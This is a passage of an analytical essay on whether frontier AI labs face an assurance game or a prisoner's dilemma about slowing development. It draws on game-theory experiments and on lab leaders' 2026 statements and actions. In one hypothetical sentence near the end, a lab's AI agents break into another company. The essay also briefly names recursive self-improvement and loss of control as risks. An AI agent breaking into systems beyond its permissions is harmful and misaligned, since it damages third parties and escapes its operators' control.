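Changing a distrustful rival's mind can also take more than one gesture. Suppose a lab thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival prefers mutual restraint. It expects a rival with such preferences to open with restraint, and thinks a committed racer would fake restraint 30% of the time in any round. It therefore puts the chance of restraint in the first round at 44%. Seeing restraint once raises its estimate for the next round to 62%, still below the trust threshold of two thirds from the running example. The lab holds back only after seeing restraint twice, when its estimate reaches 81%, so a rival that gave up after one round would conclude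 that reassurance doesn't work.

Plous built the misperception into the game, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone outside the laboratory is in a perceptual dilemma. Plous also chose the cooperative opponent's strategy, so nobody had to decide whether opening cooperatively was worth the risk. With the running example's payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), a lab that restrains for two rounds against a racing rival gives up 4 in total. It then gains 2 in each round of mutual restraint, so it needs two such rounds to break even if it is sure the rival will reciprocate, and four if it thinks the chance is one half. Reassurance is harder when both players actually have to take this kind of risk. In laboratory versions of Kydd's two-meeting game, people cooperate much less often than his model predicts, and whether they reassure each other depends heavily on how much trust they start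 with.

### Failing to coordinate without misjudging anyone

People can also end up with the worse outcome of an assurance game when everyone knows everyone's payoffs, as *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) showed. In each round, players in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

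Nobody could gain by exploiting the others. If the rest of the group chose 7, a player's best choice was 7 too. Yet within a few rounds the lowest number in every large group had fallen to 1, and most players ended up choosing 1. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

Group size explains much of this. In a simplified game where everyone chooses either 1 or 7, choosing 7 is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. A player with one partner therefore has to be at least 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. If players decide independently, a player with 15 partners has to be about 95% confident in each of them. An AI lab with four rivals would have to be about 84% confident in each.

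By this measure, five labs are closer to the large groups than to the pairs, which is discouraging. However, the experiment exaggerates the harm one defector does, because a single low number wiped out everything the others gained by choosing high ones. If four labs slow down and a fifth doesn't, the world may be somewhat safer than if all five race.

The result also poses a problem for the hypothesis, because the players knew they all had the same payoffs and so were not mistaken about anyone's preferences. They doubted that the others would cooperate, and after a round or two those doubts were justified. If frontier labs are in the same position, telling them that their rivals prefer mutual restraint will not be enough, because they may already know this.

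### What messages add

Talking can help in such a game. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross had pairs of people choose between a safe option, which gave 800 points whatever the other player did, and a risky one, which gave 1,000 if the other player chose it too and nothing otherwise. The risky option was therefore worth choosing only if a player was at least 80% sure the other would also choose it.

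Without messages, pairs in the later rounds almost always played safe and never both took the risk. Both took the risk 53% of the time when one player could first announce a choice without having to stick to it, and 91% of the time when both players could.

Second-order beliefs offer one explanation for the gap between one message and two. A player who announces the risky option doesn't know whether the other player believes it. If they think the other is only 70% likely to believe them and act on it, they will play safe, and the other player may anticipate this. When both announce the risky option, each has a sign that the other wants to take it. For labs, this suggests that a joint statement could do more than a declaration by one chief executive, even if neither is binding.

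Labs have more reason to mislead one another than these players did. A player who meant to play safe earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so had nothing to gain by luring the other into taking the risk. In the running example, by contrast, a lab that means to race would gain from a false promise of restraint. The experiment shows that cheap talk works well when players share an interest in coordinating and nobody gains from lying. It is much weaker evidence about talk between labs that aren't sure they are in that situation.

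### The name of the game

Changing a game's name can change how people play it, even if the payoffs stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, telling some that it was called the Community Game and others that it was called the Wall Street Game. About two thirds of the Community Game players cooperated in the first round, compared with about one third of the Wall Street Game players. Aaron (2024), in *Wall Street Game Teaching Note*, adds that Wall Street Game players mostly scored lower, individually and together.

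The name can affect how people play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma because many people care about more than their own winnings and dislike cheating someone who has cooperated with them. Suppose a player wins 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for cheating a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. If the guilt of cheating a cooperator is as bad as losing 2, then cheating one is worth only 2 to this player, and the game becomes an assurance game with a trust threshold of two thirds. The player will cooperate in a "Community Game" if they expect 70% of players to cooperate, but defect in a "Wall Street Game" if they expect only 40% to do so.

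This is only one explanation. People may also take the name as a sign of what behaviour is proper, which would change what they want as well as what they expect. And because they played several rounds, even a selfish player could have a reason to cooperate at first. The experiment shows that a label can change behaviour a lot, but not which of these explanations is right. If race talk makes the leaders of AI labs more suspicious of their rivals, it calls for a different remedy than if it makes them want to win.

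The other half of the experiment is more directly about misjudging rivals. Liberman and colleagues asked people who knew the players to predict what they would do. The predictors greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. They also relied on the players' reputations, which did not predict who cooperated and who defected.

A lab could be making the same mistake if it attributes a rival's racing to the chief executive's character when industry pressures would make almost any company race. The experiment is about the best experimental support for the idea that AI labs misread each other, but it is indirect. The students' acquaintances had seen them in dormitories and classrooms, while rival labs have watched one another make business decisions for years, which ought to be a better guide to their next decision.

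### Imagining the other side's view

If leaders misjudge their rivals, an obvious remedy is to ask them to consider the rival's perspective. Many scholars and commentators believe this would promote peace, according to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* in The Journal of Politics, and the idea has shaped the foreign policy of recent Democratic administrations in the US.

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested how members of the public in the United States and China responded to taking the other country's perspective. They found that it could make people more conciliatory or more hostile, depending on what they already believed about that country.

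Both reactions make sense. An American who thinks China is building warships because it feels threatened will imagine Beijing seeing American ships close to the Chinese coast, and may favour restraint. An American who thinks China wants to dominate the region will imagine a Chinese planner looking for signs of weakness, and may want to look stronger. Both have made the same effort to see China's view, but neither has learned anything new about what China wants, so the exercise only brings out what their existing beliefs imply.

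Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking and empathy carry risks as remedies for misperception. One danger in any such exercise is mirror imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as one does. American AI labs run less risk of this with one another than the United States does with China, since their leaders share a professional world. But they would still need facts about a rival, because a chief executive who already thinks a competitor is power-hungry will probably not think better of it just by imagining its perspective.

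Chief executives also don't usually decide alone. In a large experiment, Kertzer and co-authors compared how individuals and groups judged an adversary's resolve, meaning how firmly it would stand its ground. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when given new information. If boards and management teams behave like this, a lab's leaders could keep a mistaken view of a rival even after each of them had heard evidence against it. But the experiment was about resolve, and a rival can be determined not to fall behind while still preferring that everyone slow down.

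### Small prizes and a handful of firms

Most participants in these experiments were playing for very little. The whole prize in the AI-race experiment was £2, and nobody's career depended on the result. The trust threshold is a ratio, so in the running example it would still be two thirds if every payoff were a billion times larger. But real payoffs don't all grow in proportion. Losing £2 hardly affects a participant, while a lab that loses its investors may have to close. That lowers S relative to the other payoffs and raises the threshold, so experiments may overstate how readily a lab would take the first risk.

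People's scruples can also matter less when the stakes are larger. If cheating a partner feels as bad as losing £5, that feeling will stop someone from stealing £2 but probably not from stealing £50,000. Players who treat a low-stakes prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game might not do so when a fortune is at stake.

In *Friend or Foe*, Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004) used two seasons of an American television game show to study choices over larger sums. Two contestants each chose "Friend" or "Foe". If both chose Friend, they split the money. If only one chose Foe, that contestant took all of it, and if both did, they got nothing. The researchers examine the idea that many people are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate with cooperative people but would rather punish uncooperative ones. In a game played only once, such people have to judge their opponent's preferences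 before they choose, as a lab deciding whether to slow down would.

The show is a poor test of fear, however. Under the payoffs that Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues describe, a contestant who expects the other to choose Foe gets nothing either way. Such a contestant may choose Foe out of greed or spite, but not to avoid losing money. A lab that expects its rival to race does protect itself by racing, and the hypothesis depends on this motive.

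Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that something, such as a name, can change how people play, but not how large the effect would be among founders of AI companies. Those founders may be unusually competitive, unusually worried about the technology, or both. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants were anonymous strangers who couldn't talk and would never meet again, whereas lab leaders know one another, have lawyers and investors to answer to, and can hire each other's staff.

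An experiment also measures what people do on average, whereas the outcome in an industry of five labs may depend on the most aggressive one. Suppose one person in ten would race no matter what. A sample of 340 people would include about 34 of these committed racers, too few to change the average much. Five labs drawn at random from the same population would have a 41% chance of including at least one, and no experiment on volunteers can show whether the actual five do.

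A closer test of the hypothesis would give players assurance payoffs, show each player only their own, and ask what they thought the other wanted. The experimenter would then show some players the other's real payoffs and see whether they stopped racing. Field experiments on other subjects have similarly told people what those around them really think. The players would still be volunteers, but the test would separate what they want from what they believe about each other, which the AI-race experiment does not do.

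## What AI labs say they want and expect of rivals

AI lab leaders have talked about slowing down in emails, staff meetings, essays and posts on X. They often say what they want for their own lab and what they expect rivals to do. They say much less about what they think their rivals want, which is what they misjudge if the hypothesis is right.

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to be the first to build advanced AI. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Both emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

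Altman's email is mostly about what others would do, since he expected somebody to build AI whatever anyone else did. The 2017 email comes closer to a belief about a rival's preferences, but it is about what Hassabis might do after winning. Someone who would abuse a victory might still prefer that nobody race, if he thought the race dangerous enough. As in the earlier model with a prize and a catastrophe, fear of a rival's victory doesn't change which game a lab is in, but it means the lab must trust its rivals more before it will hold back.

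The founders wrote the emails privately, so they had little reason to be polite about Google. That makes the emails better evidence of distrust than most of what lab leaders have said since. But the emails are about a decade old, and Altman and Hassabis may have changed their minds about each other.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its own research it had handed over to AI. The main risk it described was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow* (2026).

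They also said that if labs had a way to check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage, with some mockery. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* adds that labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

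The offer doesn't establish that Anthropic prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. A lab that most wanted to race alone could make the same offer and even keep its word, because if verification worked, its rivals would soon catch it cheating and race again. Anthropic would have given better evidence of that preference by offering to slow down alongside the others even when nobody could check on it.

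Anthropic was clearer about what it expected others to do. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), it said that a pause by one company would mainly shift the lead to someone else. It also said that an uncoordinated slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, and it wanted to ensure that no "bad actor" could use a joint slowdown to jump ahead in secret. This last concern sounds like a belief about preferences, because someone who cheats on a joint slowdown would rather race while others hold back than join them in holding back. But Anthropic did not name anyone. It may have had a Chinese company in mind, or no one in particular, since anyone designing an agreement carefully would plan for cheating.

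Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear arms, because a developer can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo and would be strongly tempted to continue in secret. Labs are in a prisoner's dilemma if most of them would feel that temptation even when they were sure the others would stop, but they could still be in an assurance game if they would feel it only because they suspected the others of continuing.

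OpenAI has written something similar but vaguer. In *Our principles*, it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". It doesn't commit to waiting if the others refuse.

### The July letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Senior people at four competing companies signed it, including Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, and Anca Dragan of Google.

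That description fits both games, since a lab under pressure not to slow down alone could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game with too little trust. The signatories also asked only for the ability to slow down, which someone can want without having decided to use it. A chief scientist who signs a letter in favour of pacing also does not commit their employer to it.

The signatories described the race differently in their personal comments below the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI called it a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Shantanu Jain wrote that by default it was in the interest of individual companies and countries to push ahead, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. Laura Weidinger of Google objected to a "mindless race without assurances" on governance and safety, though she meant assurances to the public, not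 between labs. Will Yager of Anthropic saw both immense benefit and immense risk in AI, and wanted the world to take its time. People who see different dangers can sign the same letter and still disagree about whether they would stop if everyone else did.

They also disagreed about who should act first. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, called a US-supported effort existential for the liberties of the free world. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. He said he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

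Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Pachocki and Amodei had each privately told a journalist that they wanted a way to slow down, and the journalist had told each what the other said. Each would then know the other's view, but Pachocki might not know whether Amodei had heard about his. An open letter signed by both removes that doubt. It therefore helps correct a lab's mistakes about what its rivals want, and also its second-order errors, which are mistakes about what its rivals think of it.

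But the letter made it common knowledge only that many people at rival labs saw a possible need for coordination. A lab deciding whether to slow down also needs to know that its rivals would slow down with it, and the signatories had not promised that. Stephanie Chan of Google came closest to addressing what the leaders themselves wanted, noting that many prominent people in AI, including Google DeepMind's founder, Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. This too is support for the ability rather than for slowing down itself, but it is some evidence that Hassabis was not against restraint in principle.

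### Altman before the essay

In August Altman complained about people so nervous about the risks of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took this as an almost certain reference to Amodei. If so, Altman suspected a rival of wanting too much control over AI's direction, which is different from suspecting him of wanting to race. A lab leader with this suspicion may treat even a rival's sincere call for restraint as an attempt to gain power over everyone else.

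In the week before Amodei's essay, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could potentially pace its development, perhaps together with several other labs, but that some might not agree, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He was speaking to his own staff, so he had less reason to try to impress regulators, although the head of a company that size must expect leaks. He showed some willingness to slow down and some doubt that rivals would join. He may have expected a lab to refuse because it would rather race while others slow down, because it distrusts OpenAI, or because it sees less danger.

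Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in his own post. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs had agreed on shared safety standards. He thus wanted labs to start slowing down before they had an agreement, whereas Anthropic offered in June to slow down once others verifiably did.

### The endorsements of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September 2026, and three rivals responded with support within nine hours. Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". Altman then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown, so his support was a surprise. It gave observers who thought he was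 committed to racing some reason to doubt that.

Amodei's essay is good evidence that his preferences had changed. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier model, a joint slowdown is better than racing alone only if it removes enough of the danger, and Amodei had come to believe it would remove a lot. A rival who still judged Anthropic by its attitude in 2023 would have had an outdated view of its preferences.

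He committed Anthropic to taking only one of his three steps on its own, letting in embedded evaluators. He wanted labs in democratic countries to set common limits on the pace of AI, with government support where the law hindered coordination. Coordination, he wrote, would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This suggests that he wants mutual restraint but fears the commercial disadvantage of restraining Anthropic alone.

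The endorsements may have been only modest evidence that the three rivals preferred mutual restraint to racing alone. A rival with that preference would probably have endorsed the essay, but a committed racer might well have done so too. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Suppose Amodei thought each rival was 60% likely to prefer mutual restraint, and that a rival with that preference had a 90% chance of endorsing the essay, compared with 60% for a committed racer. Each endorsement should then have raised his estimate for that rival only from 60% to 69%. If he treated the rivals' preferences as independent, the chance that all three preferred mutual restraint would have risen from about 22% to 33%.

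Altman gave more detail a few days later, in a statement described in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said labs did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting, and that pacing would be "well worth this cost". He wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Taken literally, this means OpenAI would refuse to race recklessly whatever its rivals did, so it would not need assurance. But Altman did not say what speed would be reckless, and he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.

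Besides the danger of losing control of AI, he named the danger that one person or company might use it to impose their view of the world on everyone else. In emails from 2015 and 2017, the founders expressed much the same fear about Google. Anyone with this fear has reason to want nobody to win quickly, but also to dread being the only one to slow down.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join in. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign, he told the labs to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. This is weak evidence of his views. Even if the account is accurate, it shows that he objected to coordination, not that he would race while everyone else held back, though a rival could easily take it that way. Altman's doubt that every lab would agree to a joint slowdown was also looking well founded.

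China was the other obstacle. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, "unpaced" projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This prediction assumes that American labs slow down alone. He did not say whether Chinese developers would keep racing if they could be sure that the Americans had slowed down too, so his prediction does not show whether they are committed racers.

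### The essays of 30 November

Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it he called for a law that would bind every frontier lab, and said that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". That seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others did. Perhaps he was rejecting a pause under present conditions, since one of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, while the June offer assumed that developers everywhere had verifiably slowed. Still, a rival could reasonably be unsure how much restraint Anthropic wants.

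In the essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice once a few candidates have told them this. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

If he is right, Anthropic's competitors respond to what it does and will adopt a safer practice when it helps them hire. But this doesn't show that they want to slow down. A company that would most like to race while the others hold back would also copy a popular safety practice to win back recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also raises the possibility that candidates mention a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The other companies would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits, and their mistake would be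 making the industry safer.

Amodei also said that Anthropic, acting alone, would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. He recommended that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The gap is consistent with a lab that wants more restraint than it dares to show alone, but also with one that wants credit for restraint while giving up little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, the waits would add 84 days in total.

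On the same day, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* on OpenAI's website. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, and that its pause in September had a "real competitive cost".

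This is the clearest statement that a lab lacks assurance. If OpenAI's leaders were sure that their rivals would race regardless, they would have no reason to complain of not knowing. The complaint came eleven weeks after three rival leaders had publicly called for or endorsed a slower pace, so those statements evidently had not resolved OpenAI's uncertainty. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI wanted common standards partly so that developers who put safety first would not lose out to others, a concern that makes sense in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

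Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every lab should be willing to say the same. This is weak evidence of a strong preference for restraint, because almost anyone could agree with it, including the confident lab in the earlier model, which races only because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

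### A mistake about rivals, or a lack of assurance?

Sorting the statements by what they reveal shows how uneven the evidence is.

| Speaker | What the speaker wants | What the speaker thinks rivals want | What the speaker expects rivals to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2015–17 | Someone other than Google to build advanced AI first | Hassabis might want to dominate | Somebody will build it anyway |
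| Anthropic, June 2026 | To slow down if others verifiably do | A "bad actor" might cheat | The least cautious would catch up |
| Signatories of the July letter | Tools for slowing down | – | Competitive pressure stops each company from slowing alone |
| Altman, to staff, September | To pace, perhaps with other labs | – | Some labs may not agree |
| Musk and Hassabis, 12 September | A slower pace | – | – |
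| Zuckerberg, September | Self-policing without a "cartel" | – | – |
| Amodei, September and November | A slower pace, but no pause | – | Chinese projects would pull ahead, while other companies copy practices that attract recruits |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Shared limits and safeguards | – | Unknown whether rivals have comparable standards |

Unlike the Cold War leaders whose accusations Plous compared, the lab leaders of 2026 hardly ever accuse a named competitor of wanting to race while everyone else holds back. Instead, they blame competitive pressure, China or the lack of common rules. This counts against the version of the hypothesis in which labs believe their rivals are committed to racing. It fits better with a version in which labs think their rivals might well want to slow down but can't count on them to do it.

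But a chief executive has good reasons not to say in public what he thinks of a competitor's motives. He may need the competitor's support for a law, and his lawyers will advise him to be careful. The most hostile remarks about a named rival come from private emails that became public only through a lawsuit. If the emails and messages of 2026 also become public, they may show different views from those in the essays.

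Lab leaders also often speak of "competitors" or "other developers" as a group, though a lab might trust some rivals and not others. If Altman thought that Hassabis would gladly slow down but Zuckerberg would not, he could truthfully tell his staff that some labs might not agree. He would not be mistaken about Hassabis, and he might be right about Zuckerberg. Identifying a mistake requires comparing what a lab thinks a particular rival wants with what that rival does want, and public statements rarely reveal both.

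### Reasons not to take the labs at their word

The simplest doubt is that these statements are cheap talk. Anthropic's June offer commits it to nothing unless its rivals verifiably slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the rivals would never slow down. The offer is empty if that belief is right, but the hypothesis is that such beliefs about rivals may be mistaken. In that case, Anthropic may one day have to honour the offer or break its word in public, so making it carried some risk.

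Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches. A company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so the warning is better evidence than an essay would be that Anthropic expects restraint to hurt it. But a prospectus lists many risks that may never happen, and this one gives no evidence of what the competitors want.

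David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that protect them from competition. On the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace their development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season stunt. But refusing to go first would not prove either, because in an assurance game a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still race until it is confident enough that its rivals will slow down too. A law that binds them all is one way to give it that confidence. Altman had accepted part of the dare when he said that labs need not wait for legislation.

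The charge is more serious when it concerns the rules' effects. If a law slowed Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, then in the terms of the two games Anthropic would be asking to race while others held back, and calling that mutual restraint. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made much the same argument against Amodei's plan. He said that rules designed for labs that can afford large legal teams let the incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. Tech Trenches adds that testing, evaluators and a long wait cost a rich company relatively little, while a lab trying to reach the frontier would pay the same with far less money.

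But Amodei's proposed law would bind labs at or near the frontier, including Anthropic, and much of the burden would fall equally on its largest rivals. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and says that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, strongly agrees with both points. A company seeking favourable regulation would more naturally ask for a single federal rule and protection from lawsuits.

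However, Tech Trenches reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October and would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days later, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change that part. The public position is less consistent with regulatory capture than the private draft was. Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, or it may ask for different things when it thinks few people are watching.

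A lab's self-interested reasons for wanting a slowdown would not by themselves refute the hypothesis. A lab that supports a joint slowdown because it is tired, short of chips or worried about its share price still prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, as long as it would accept the same limits as everyone else. But that preference may disappear when its business improves, so rivals would be right not to rely on it.

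The timing of the statements has also aroused suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on 1 June, three days before its call for a way to pause. The company's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay, and its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the November essay. Frightening investors with warnings about a product's power could also be a good way to advertise it.

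Tech Trenches admits it can't prove that anyone timed these events. The share price had another likely cause, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that track the index had to buy. AI companies also launch products and raise money so often that coincidences are common. If a company has twelve such events a year, evenly spaced, a statement on a random day has a 69% chance of falling within ten days of one. Altman's announcement also didn't fit this pattern, since he said in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

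### A questionnaire for lab leaders

Better evidence would come from a survey modelled on the one Plous gave to senators, which would ask lab leaders about each rival by name. It would first have to define restraint, since a leader might accept one kind and refuse another. For each kind, it could then ask:

1. How do you rank the four outcomes for your own lab: everyone restrains, only your lab races, everyone races, and only your lab restrains?
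2. How do you think each rival ranks the four outcomes for itself?
3. How do you think each rival would say that your lab ranks them?
4. How likely is each rival to restrain as things stand, and how likely would it be if it were certain that all the others would?
5. How likely would your rivals' restraint have to be before your lab restrained too?

If labs ranked mutual restraint first but thought their rivals ranked racing alone first, they would be in a perceptual dilemma. If each lab got its rivals' rankings right but expected them to race anyway, the problem would be a lack of assurance. A wrong answer to the third question would reveal a second-order error. The survey should also ask each leader how likely a catastrophe is, with and without the extra time, to distinguish labs that distrust each other from labs that disagree about the danger.

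Leaders might not answer honestly, which was the main weakness of Plous's survey. An intermediary could collect sealed answers and publish only the totals. If four of five leaders ranked mutual restraint first, each of the four would learn that three rivals agreed and one did not. Anonymity would protect the dissenter, but the other four would not know which rival to fear.

Employees could answer more freely, because individual answers are harder to trace in a large group. Anthropic already polls its staff about other things, and in March 2026 it asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with AI. Suppose 1,000 employees across the labs are asked whether they would rather their own lab raced alone than everyone held back, and each tosses a coin in private before answering. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth. Nobody can tell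 whether a particular person said yes because of the coin. But if 600 people say yes, about 500 of them did so because they got heads. The other 100 are among the roughly 500 who told the truth, so about 20% of that group would rather race alone.

Employees don't decide how fast their companies go, so their answers could only supplement the leaders'. Last, and most usefully, the intermediary would show the leaders how their rivals had ranked the outcomes, then ask the fourth and fifth questions again. If a leader had misjudged a rival and now expected it to restrain itself, comparing the two answers would show whether this correction was large enough to change what the lab did.

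## What AI labs did when one of them held back

A chief executive can write a post endorsing a slower pace in a minute, but stopping a training run costs money. The labs' actions in 2026 are therefore better evidence of what they want than their statements.

Suppose one lab visibly slows down and its rivals say they approve. If the rivals have assurance payoffs but had mistaken the lab for a committed racer, the slowdown should correct their mistake and lead them to slow down too. If they have prisoner's dilemma payoffs or are committed racers, they should keep going despite their stated approval and use the gap to win customers or take the lead. If the labs know each other's preferences but aren't confident that anyone will act on them, a real slowdown should help, though it may have to last a while before anyone relies on it.

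When a rival carries on after one lab holds back, it is hard to tell whether the rival is taking advantage or wants mutual restraint but doesn't yet trust the first lab enough. Its releases don't settle this, because a model released two weeks after a competitor's slowdown almost certainly went into training long before. The start date of the rival's next big training run would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely learn it.

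### How much a slowdown has to cost

A slowdown reassures rivals only if it is a costly signal, one that a committed racer wouldn't find worthwhile. A large sacrifice doesn't guarantee this. In the running example, a lab with assurance payoffs gets 2 when everyone races and 4 when everyone holds back, so it gains 2 if its rivals trust it enough to hold back. A committed racer gains just as much from their trust, because it gets 4 instead of 2 if it races while the others hold back. If a delay reduces both kinds of lab's payoffs by the same amount, either both will find it worthwhile or neither will.

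A delay can distinguish a lab that fears a catastrophe from a racer if that lab values the extra time to make its model safe. If the time is worth 1 to it, the lab will accept a loss of up to 3 from the delay, while a racer that doesn't care about the extra safety will accept a loss of only up to 2. Accepting a loss of 2.5 would therefore show that a lab is willing to hold back, but accepting a loss of 0.5 would not, because a racer would also accept that much to make its rivals relax. These figures assume that the delay is certain to win the rivals' trust.

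Rivals must also be able to see the delay, and it must not be one that any lab would have had to make anyway. For example, a lab whose AI agents have just broken into another company will stop to fix them, whatever it thinks of mutual restraint.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and Mythos

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026 in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic's explanation concerned what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would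 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old pledge was to hold back even if everyone else raced. A lab with assurance payoffs has good reason to drop such a pledge if it doubts its rivals, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to drop it regardless, so we can't tell from the change which game Anthropic is in. The condition about a lead makes sense in an assurance game, because a lab that is well ahead loses less if it pauses alone. If a lead raised S in the running example from 0 to 1.5, the trust threshold would fall from 67% to 33%. But the change also gave rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic when the race is close, which is when they would most need to count on it.

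In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley offers a rationale for Anthropic's position. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if another lab does. Anthropic would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. On these figures, it would still prefer a joint slowdown that raised the chance above 80%. But a rival may also think AI is more likely to go well if it develops the technology itself, and would then see a pause by Anthropic as a chance to get ahead.

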